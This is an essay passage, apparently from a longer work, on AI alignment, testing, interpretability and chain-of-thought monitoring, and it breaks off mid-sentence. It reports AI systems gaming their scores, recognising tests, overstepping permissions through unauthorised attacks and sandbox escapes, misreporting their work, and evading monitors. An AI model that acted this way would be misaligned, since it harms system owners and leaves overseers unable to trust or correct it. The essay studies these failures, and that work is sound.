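The method that turned language models into assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Programmers then train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score *r*, so that

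P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula gives 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A leads by 2. The programmers then adjust the language model until its answers earn high scores, without anyone having to write down what a good answer is.

This worked well enough to produce chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. It also passed on the raters' weaknesses, as Yudkowsky had warned. People like to be told they are right, so models learned to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, a behavior called sycophancy.

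### Ten faults and an automated repairer

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an attempt to have AI systems repair such faults. The researchers picked ten that existing benchmarks can measure, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). For each fault, they set five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on a small open model with about two to seven billion weights.

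Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. It wasn't allowed to use benchmark questions or to copy answers from a stronger model. The score came from three to five benchmarks, and for each one the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect result the method had closed:

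closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the cube root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third would therefore score zero, while one that closed 30% on all three would score 30%. They also threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

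For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark that the automated researchers never saw. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced bad behaviour in nearly all comparisons using Petri, a tool in which an AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation.

These results favour Pope and Shah. If training only taught models to pass particular tests, the improvement should have disappeared on the unseen ones. But Chen and colleagues also found that training against a single benchmark didn't improve results on other tests. As the opacity argument holds, several different goals are consistent with passing one test. Adding more varied tests ruled some of those goals out, but this approach depends on somebody thinking of the right kinds of tests to add.

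The repairs were also partial. In sycophancy runs that tested how much the researchers' setup helped, the full system closed only 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another. A developer could reasonably be pleased with that improvement, even though the model would still be sycophantic.

The comparison with human researchers was uneven, which makes the automated methods' win less impressive. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through ordinary random error, the highest score would on average be more than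 two and a half standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as runs without one.

The automated researchers sometimes cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an automated researcher had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score by chance. In others, it had imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method. The monitor's count can't show how much cheating it missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their systems weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

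In a further trial, they gave Claude Sonnet 5 a slightly more capable model to train, an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had brought the model's alignment score to 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 training examples, whereas Meta had used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score Sonnet 5 was trying to raise came from Petri, which had been an independent test for the small models.

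If a weaker model can repair a stronger one, developers might have each model align the next, much as Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky in 2021. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from May 2026, argues that this could fail even if no AI sabotages the work, because much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. People and AI systems could overlook the same systematic error, and developers would then be confident in a successor that they had failed to align.

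Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing faults with benchmarks, so we can learn little from their success about faults nobody can measure. They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. An automated researcher can try many ideas when each experiment takes half an hour, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and testing each idea then takes days. They didn't check whether their repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

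### Better test scores and a worse risk rating

Anthropic's recent models have done steadily better on its main alignment test, an automated audit that scores a model's behaviour in simulated situations. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported the best results of any model so far. It found Opus 5.5 much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed its permitted limits. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents to the audit.

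*Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios. Even if a model passed all of them and they resembled real use, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.15%, or 1.5 million failures in a billion uses.

Anthropic's rating of the danger got worse while the scores were improving. Its *2025 pilot risk report* judged the risk from misaligned autonomous actions by Claude Opus 4 to be "very low, but not completely negligible". In July 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still rated alignment risk as "very low". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, rated it "low", citing recent incidents in cyber evaluations. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment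 at "low".

The ratings cover slightly different things, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, Anthropic concluded something from the incidents that it had not concluded from rising audit scores, which is roughly what someone who distrusts tests would expect. A defender of testing can answer that Anthropic noticed the incidents and corrected its estimate.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how the case for "low" is structured. It claims, among other things, that severe, undiscovered misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across the board is "very unlikely", and it gives four grounds. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and separately based on its alignment assessment. It concludes only "somewhat unlikely" from experiments with deliberately harmful training and from the particular training it used.

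Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Two that each cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a fifth would together cut them to a twenty-fifth. But the second adds much less if both depend on the model not recognising tests, and it does recognise them. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. Yudkowsky has worried about such sudden changes for years.

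Outside evaluators have checked only some of this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had ten business days to test whether Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research, and did not try to judge the model's alignment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, contributed to the alignment tests of Opus 5.

Progress was uneven as well. In Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use, run without the extra safeguards it applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared and helped most often with legitimate security work. It handled longer conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but those about tracking, surveillance and influence operations worse. Obeying a malicious user is a different fault from pursuing a hidden goal, but developers who repair models by retraining them are familiar with one behaviour getting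 worse while another improves.

### When a model recognises the test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried to train two models out of covert behaviour, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They gave the models written rules against it and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. On a wide range of tests unlike the training examples, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini.

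The models improved a lot in new situations, probably more than a pessimist would have predicted. But they sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they thought they were being tested, and they behaved better when they thought so. In a separate experimental run, this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Some arithmetic helps to judge how much of the improvement awareness could explain. Suppose o3 had become perfectly honest whenever it recognised a test, and otherwise acted covertly as often as before:

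measured rate = old rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Recognising 20.6% of the tests would lower the measured rate only from 13% to about 10%, and the model would have to recognise 97% of them to reach 0.4%. So unless models notice tests far more often than they write down, most of the improvement was probably real. Doubt remains about awareness that never appears in the written reasoning, and about the rare high-stakes cases, which may also be the most obviously artificial.

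Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the blogger thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. The opacity argument was right about the direction of the effect, since models do behave somewhat better when they think they are being tested, but the effect's modest size is better news for testers. Developers can fix a test by making it more realistic, but they have to keep doing so as models get better at telling tests from real use.

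### Bad behaviour that nobody trained

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, can also create problems outside the subject of those examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on one bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave on questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

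*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a case in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 40.7%. Its honesty score on MASK, a benchmark of whether a model will state something it knows to be false, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The honesty score was already mediocre before the fine-tuning, even though the model looked perfect on the misalignment test.

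The researchers then pushed the damaged model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty while it was running. Two versions of this raised its honesty on MASK to 79.4% and 74.6%, higher than before the damage. The model still gave misaligned answers 24.2% and 20.8% of the time, so about half of the other damage remained.

Other researchers have found the effect less general than it first seemed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Usually the model learned the narrow task before it became broadly misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance. The effect tended to be more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity, but that figure is rough because it comes from only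 12 models.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that both the misalignment and its cure depend on trivial details of the data. At first, a few good examples seemed to make a misaligned model behave well again almost at once, but the main reason was a difference in the length of the answers. Anyone who had stopped testing there would have misunderstood why the cure worked. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could push models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

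A more promising repair comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Its experimenters identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that seemed to carry the bad behaviour. If *h* is the list of numbers at some point in the network and u₁, u₂ and so on are perpendicular directions of length one, they replaced it throughout the fine-tuning with

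h′ = h − (h · u₁)u₁ − (h · u₂)u₂ − …

The new list has no component left in any of those directions. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the original directions to a model that had no bad training produced misalignment.

If the opacity argument is right, training should have effects that nobody could read off from the training data, and here it did. Pope's view that models absorb human patterns from human writing also fits the result quite well. If the model had already learned what an ill-intentioned character is like, bad examples might bring that character out. Researchers discovered the problem by testing models on questions far from the subject of the training, and they can now often prevent it. They still disagree about its cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says it is an open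 question why the effects of narrow training spread so widely, and points out that different kinds of fine-tuning can produce different kinds of misalignment. A remedy that works on one kind may therefore fail on another.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

By the summer of 2026, the most serious failures involved agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. During a cybersecurity exercise, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without authorisation. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, later investigations found similar unauthorised access aimed at United Nations and Australian government systems.

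In this case, the failure happened during testing, and testing did not catch it early. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Anthropic saw milder versions in its own monitoring. Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At exactly 0.01%, a billion completions would contain 100,000 such attempts. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. This looks more like Layzell's evolved radio than like an AI secretly planning against its makers. If that is the usual pattern, developers face a somewhat easier problem than hidden goals, although a hack could harm the computer's owner just as much either way.

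Monitoring was faster in a later case. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an automated alert came after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had taken further precautions. As Shah had predicted, people saw the failure and responded, but a system capable of irreversible damage might do it in less than two and a half hours.

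Eight days after this incident, it became public that OpenAI had shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the work it was permitted to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

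This is the best recent example of testing working as intended, because the tests revealed a fault before release and the company gave up a product launch as a result. Training had also made the model worse in the respects that matter here. According to Mint, OpenAI had reduced what Jain called "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, and had to weigh persistence against unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. If developers reward a model for finishing difficult tasks, it may learn to treat a missing permission as one more difficulty. GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was also unreliable in this respect. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, it was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through other people's software.

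Withholding a model protects its users, but that summer's incidents happened during training and evaluation, before there were any users. OpenAI found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra by testing but had not repaired it by the end of September. It plans to keep the underlying model and put it through more reinforcement learning, Asianet Newsable reports.

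## What interpretability has and has not made visible

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model, not just how it behaves in tests. Their results are the best evidence for or against the premise that deep networks are too opaque to align. That premise combines three claims, which people often defend or attack as if they were one.

1. Networks are opaque by default. Someone who trains one and does nothing further won't know why it gives the answers it gives.
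2. Networks will stay too opaque to verify. Nobody will develop tools in time that can establish that a powerful network has no dangerous goal.
3. No partial view will be enough. Tools that show only some of what happens inside a network can't make it safe to use.

Many people accept that neural networks are opaque by default but expect interpretability tools to fix this. MIRI's defenders also have to argue that good enough tools won't exist in time and that imperfect ones won't do. Otherwise, there was much less reason to look for a different kind of AI.

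Dario Amodei, who in 2013 had been hopeful about looking inside AI systems, agrees that they are opaque but does not accept the conclusion drawn from this. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". His company, Anthropic, had a team working on the problem.

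### From neurons to features

The simplest method is to study one unit, or neuron, at a time. Researchers run many pictures through an image network, record how strongly the neuron responds to each, and look for what the pictures with the strongest responses have in common. This gives them a guess, such as "this neuron detects wheels". According to Amodei, researchers identified some neurons like this between 2014 and 2020 and worked out how they were connected. For example, a car detector combined the activity of wheel detectors just below with other visual signals.

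Language models were harder to interpret. Anthropic's researchers found a few neurons that stood for one word or idea, but the vast majority responded to a mix of unrelated ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a likely reason, called superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can represent more features (properties of its input, such as "red" or "written in French") than it has neurons if it gives each feature a pattern spread over several neurons.

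Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Suppose that three features A, B and C have these patterns:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

We can read how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the current activity by the feature's pattern, number by number, adding the products and replacing a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the activity is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and 0 for the others, which is correct. If A and B are both present, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, their patterns cancel to (0, 0), and the network loses all three.

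These errors matter little if the features are rare. When each occurs in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 0.03% of inputs. The network has gained a third feature with little added error. But anyone who studies the first neuron by itself will find that it reacts to all three.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that superposition emerges when features are sparse, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs. A better list of what single neurons respond to would therefore not have solved the problem.

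A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It takes in the activity *x* at one place in the model and gives out a much longer list *f*, in which most entries are zero and each of the others is the strength of one candidate feature. It is a small neural network in its own right, with one step that picks the features and another that rebuilds the original activity from them:

f = max(0, E·x + b)

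x̂ = D·f + d

E and D are tables of weights, and b and d are lists of constants. Gradient descent adjusts all of them to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term is the error in rebuilding the activity, and the sum penalises using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. In the two-neuron example, the activity (1, 0) could be A at strength 1, or A at strength 2 with B and C each at strength 1, since B and C together make (−1, 0). Both rebuild the activity perfectly, but their total strengths are 1 and 4, so the first, simpler answer has the smaller penalty.

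Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, or have an AI system do so. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for music that expresses discontent. When the researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, so the feature did influence its behaviour. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

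In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe is a much simpler tool, a weighted sum of the model's activity fitted to examples that people have labelled. It did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt that were missing from its training data. Probes that used the autoencoder's features did clearly worse on those new kinds. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority afterwards.

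This was a serious setback, because detecting harmful intent is the sort of task that sparse autoencoder features should have made easier. Probes still aren't a substitute, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, and there are none for a goal that nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders were attractive because they might find something unexpected.

### Tracing a single answer

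A list of features shows what a model represents, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* describes a method for tracing how it does so, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The method takes one prompt and the model's answer and produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features involved and how they influence each other.

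The researchers trained a replacement model that uses 30 million mostly readable features in place of many of the original's neurons. The replacement is not exact, so for each prompt they add "error nodes" to make up the difference. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves from earlier words to later ones, without trying to explain them. Then they calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones, remove the minor features and group the rest by hand. Since the result describes the replacement, they have to check it by suppressing the same features in the original model.

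One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the real model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model looks up the state first, at least some of the time. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well.

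In another case, the model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made it write a line that ended naturally in "habit". This suggests that the model planned its rhyme in advance, though many people had supposed that a program trained to predict the next word would improvise until it needed one.

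Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs showed only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found planned words in only about half the poems. In the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model had no plan or their tool had missed it. The same ambiguity would be alarming in a search for hidden goals. They warned that the method would very likely miss computation that mattered for safety.

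### Looking for a planted goal

In an auditing test, one group of researchers trains a fault into a model, and other groups try to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. They taught a model that the reward models used in its training had fixed biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they included chocolate, and trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

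Three of the four teams found the hidden goal, all except the one that could only send the model questions. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. But all three could also search the training data, which discussed the biases, so their success doesn't show that the tools alone would have been enough.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a model with this kind of goal. They were surprised to find features for the biases active in every conversation with a user, even when the biases were irrelevant. A goal that is always active is easier to find, but another result was less encouraging. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", mostly because general cooking features led directly to that word. The bias features contributed only weakly, although suppressing them was enough to change the answer to "vegetables".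 Training had apparently made part of the biased behavior a habit that no longer depended on the goal.

Auditing tests are valuable because somebody knows the right answer. But they probably make the tools look better than they are, because the investigators know there is something to find and the trainers worked hard to put it there. Nobody knows how closely a goal that arose by accident would resemble one that researchers planted.

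### Reading unspoken words

The most impressive recent advance is Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. They looked for concepts that a model was ready to put into words, whether or not it did.

At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers *h*, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights *W* turns the list into a score for every word or word fragment the model can write. The new tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates what a list from a middle layer would make the model say later:

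J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

The derivative measures how much a small change to the middle list would affect the final one, at the same position or a later one. The researchers averaged it over a thousand texts, which filters out how a concept is used in any particular context and leaves the model's general tendency to mention it. Norm and softmax only rescale the numbers. The lens therefore turns a list of activity that no one can read into a ranked list of words.

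The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". They also told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence, and the lens showed "orange".

Only a small part of the model's activity can be read in this way. Typically about 25 of the lens's directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activity. But the readable part affects the model's answers much more than the rest does. For a typical concept, it accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in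 only 5%.

The lens also showed things that the models' output did not. During Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in a program and decided to insert a fake one. The lens showed "panic" at the moment the model changed course, and "fake" before it had written any word related to deception. In the model with the planted goal, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when someone asked for 17 times 23. It never showed either word in a comparison model without the goal, and an older version of the lens found neither word in the model with the goal.

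The researchers knew which two words to count, but an investigator who didn't would have had to notice them in a list of 25, among ordinary entries such as "assistant" and "chat". A second experiment is more convincing here because it used general words like "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". These words appeared when a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks was about to write an innocent program for checking credit card numbers. The model had already received some safety training, which weakened the signal but didn't remove it.

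Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to study how models behave in tests. They put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged situation where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It recognised the test in 71% of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. When they removed the directions for words like "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model described the situation as a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. This intervention inside the model showed that recognising the test was part of the reason it had behaved well, but not the main reason, since it still refrained from blackmail in about 93% of runs.

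The method has considerable limits. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It shows that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active but not how they are related. It finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, and some of its lists make no sense.

When the researchers removed the readable part, the model could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but its score on questions that needed two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero. Anthropic says in its summary that most of what a language model does doesn't involve this part. Gurnee and colleagues therefore suggest that a harmful behaviour practised often enough could become automatic and no longer show up through the lens. They do not claim that watching these words would be enough for safety.

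They also tried to change what a model thinks about by training it to explain the relevant ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. It then behaved better even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing those words undid part of the improvement on a test of deception. This is an interesting answer to the claim that people can't direct what happens inside a network. But the training could make the lens less useful as a check, because a model trained this way might show the word "honest" whether or not it was being honest.

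Using the lens doesn't require Anthropic's resources. It needs one multiplication per layer and no extra training, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Reasoning that anyone can read

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can read this text without special tools and check it for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't.

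A model's written reasoning isn't always a true account of how it got its answer. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the model worked backwards from a target answer, inventing an intermediate figure that would lead to it. But on difficult problems a model often needs to write things down. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the readable part of Sonnet 4.5's internal activity did much less damage to its arithmetic when it could write out its working. A model is easier to monitor to the extent that it needs to write out its plans.

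In 2025 several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called monitoring models' written reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. At first the method held up well. Bishop (2026), in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*, reported in March that OpenAI had given 13 models simple instructions about their written reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lower-case letters, and that the models had mostly failed to follow them. Models that can't control their reasoning in these ways will probably also struggle to keep a plot out of it.

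But six months later, in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, OpenAI reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra and calls this an improvement, which it is for following instructions but not for monitoring. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

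OpenAI offers some reassurance. Its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It saw no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking reasoning, so it thinks evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also judged Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

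That last figure is hard to interpret. If the system that raises the flags relies partly on the model's written reasoning, a model that reveals less there will be flagged less often even if it behaves the same way. The system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports decreases in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations, not only on tests that encourage evasion. The card calls the fall "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

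Astra's design may make this worse in future. The model reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before writing a word, so more of the reasoning can happen in numbers instead of text. Several safety experts told Fortune, in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), that they feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read the reasoning at all. They weren't necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. According to the LessWrong post, written reasoning will very probably be unable to serve its present purpose within a year.

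Research can reduce the opacity of AI models, but developers can also increase it by changing the design or training, and they may have commercial reasons to. OpenAI concluded that people need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought, which makes tools like the Jacobian lens more important.

### Amodei's deadline

Amodei described a race between interpretability and the abilities of AI. He wanted the equivalent of a medical scanner for leading models, which could find a wide range of faults, including any tendency to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly on having it within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which on his estimates could be three to nine years before the scanner.

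Anthropic's nearer goal, that interpretability should reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027, looks ambitious, though the company still has some time and the tools have improved a lot since the essay. In 2025 its researchers needed an elaborate graph to follow one answer. The 2026 lens can give a rough reading of any passage almost at once. But in July 2026 its developers called it a useful but incomplete addition to the auditor's tools, and they hadn't measured what share of real faults it would find.

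Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, lowered his expectations for the field in 2025. He had once hoped that researchers could take a network apart and understand it completely, but he no longer thought this likely. He agrees with Amodei on most of the facts, but he argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. He still considers the research worth doing as one safeguard among several, and he wants researchers to test their methods on practical tasks and prefer the simplest one that works.

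Yudkowsky set a different kind of test on the forecasting site Manifold, with himself as the judge. To pass, someone must find a useful pattern inside a language model before 2027, and the pattern's meaning must be one that would have been unfamiliar to researchers in 2006. He mentions an experiment in which researchers found, inside a model, the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France and changed it so that the model put the tower in Rome. That wouldn't count, because programmers had long been able to represent such a fact by hand. In May 2026, traders put the chance of success at 26%.

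The work on unspoken words probably wouldn't count either, because the theory of the brain that inspired it was well known by 2006. Yudkowsky's question is a fair test of whether people understand what makes language models so much more capable than older programs, but a poor test of whether they can catch a model lying. For that, finding the concept "secretly" in a model at the right moment could be extremely useful, even though the concept is very old.

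### The case that opacity is overstated

Some people think even the claim that neural networks are opaque by default is exaggerated. One argument comes from deep learning theory. The LessWrong post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* recommends a book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, who treat a network as physicists treat a gas. A gas is easier to understand through its temperature, pressure and volume, and the law that connects them, than through the position and speed of every molecule. The book looks for similar large-scale quantities in networks by studying the average behaviour of all the networks that could result from different random starting weights.

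The theory makes testable predictions. For example, it gives the size of the training steps for different layers and shows that a network whose depth is close to its width will behave chaotically. These results help people build networks that learn well.

A commenter asked whether, if GPT-3 wrongly says that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland, anyone can tell from the weights whether it believes this or is playing dumb. A general theory of why training works doesn't answer that, just as the gas laws don't reveal where one molecule is going. The post's author largely conceded the point, but hoped that the theory might supply concepts for detecting lies. The commenter is right. The post refutes the claim that nobody knows why deep learning works, but a different claim matters for safety.

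Another argument is that networks are surprisingly simple in places. A weighted sum can detect harmful intent, and the Jacobian lens still produces sensible words after replacing all the later layers with a single table of numbers. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) notes that networks often compute something close to a weighted sum. But he doesn't think this makes them transparent, because in his view nonlinearity isn't what makes them opaque.

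Søgaard defines a network as inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. To find the cause, he takes a small model that everyone can follow, such as a decision tree with four outcomes, and adds one property at a time. He finds that size makes the model opaque, while continuous numbers and nonlinear functions don't. No reader could follow a tree with millions of nested conditions, even though each condition is clear. This supports the doubts that Muehlhauser raised in 2013 about his own ranking of methods by transparency. It also means that the opacity is real but not unique to neural networks.

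The strongest argument is that researchers can measure and alter anything they like inside a network, though Yudkowsky's phrase about opaque matrices can make it sound as if they can't. They can copy a network, replay the same sentence to it a thousand times and change one connection each time, which a neuroscientist can't do with a brain. To check what the Texas features did, for example, they gave the model the same prompt again and altered part of its internal activity.

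Researchers with access to a network can experiment on it, but they still have to decide which experiments to run, and they can't run them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 entries allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of only ten entries each. To know how the network will behave on prompts nobody has tried, researchers need an explanation that covers those prompts.

### How the three claims stand

Neural networks are opaque by default, and the people who know them best accept this. After a decade of work, they could satisfactorily follow how a small model reached its answer for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, they now have some idea of what happens inside, because they can find individual concepts, follow some chains of reasoning and change the result.

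Whether networks will stay too opaque to verify is a forecast, and so far it has held. Verification means ruling something out, which is much harder than finding an example. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that a scan finds such goals with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds nothing, the chance that the goal is there anyway is

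0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

With *d* at 25%, the risk falls only from 10% to 7.7%. With *d* at 90%, it falls to 1.1%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise wrote that a clean result from their method could justify only a modest change of opinion. Nobody knows *d* for goals that arise by accident, because researchers would need a collection of confirmed cases to measure it. The trend in the tools is encouraging but the trend in written reasoning is not, so the record doesn't justify confidence in either direction about the next ten years.

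The claim that no partial view will be enough is the weakest of the three. A tool that misses most things can still be very useful against a plan with many steps. If a monitor has a 10% chance of noticing each step, and the chances are independent, then over fifty steps it will notice something with probability

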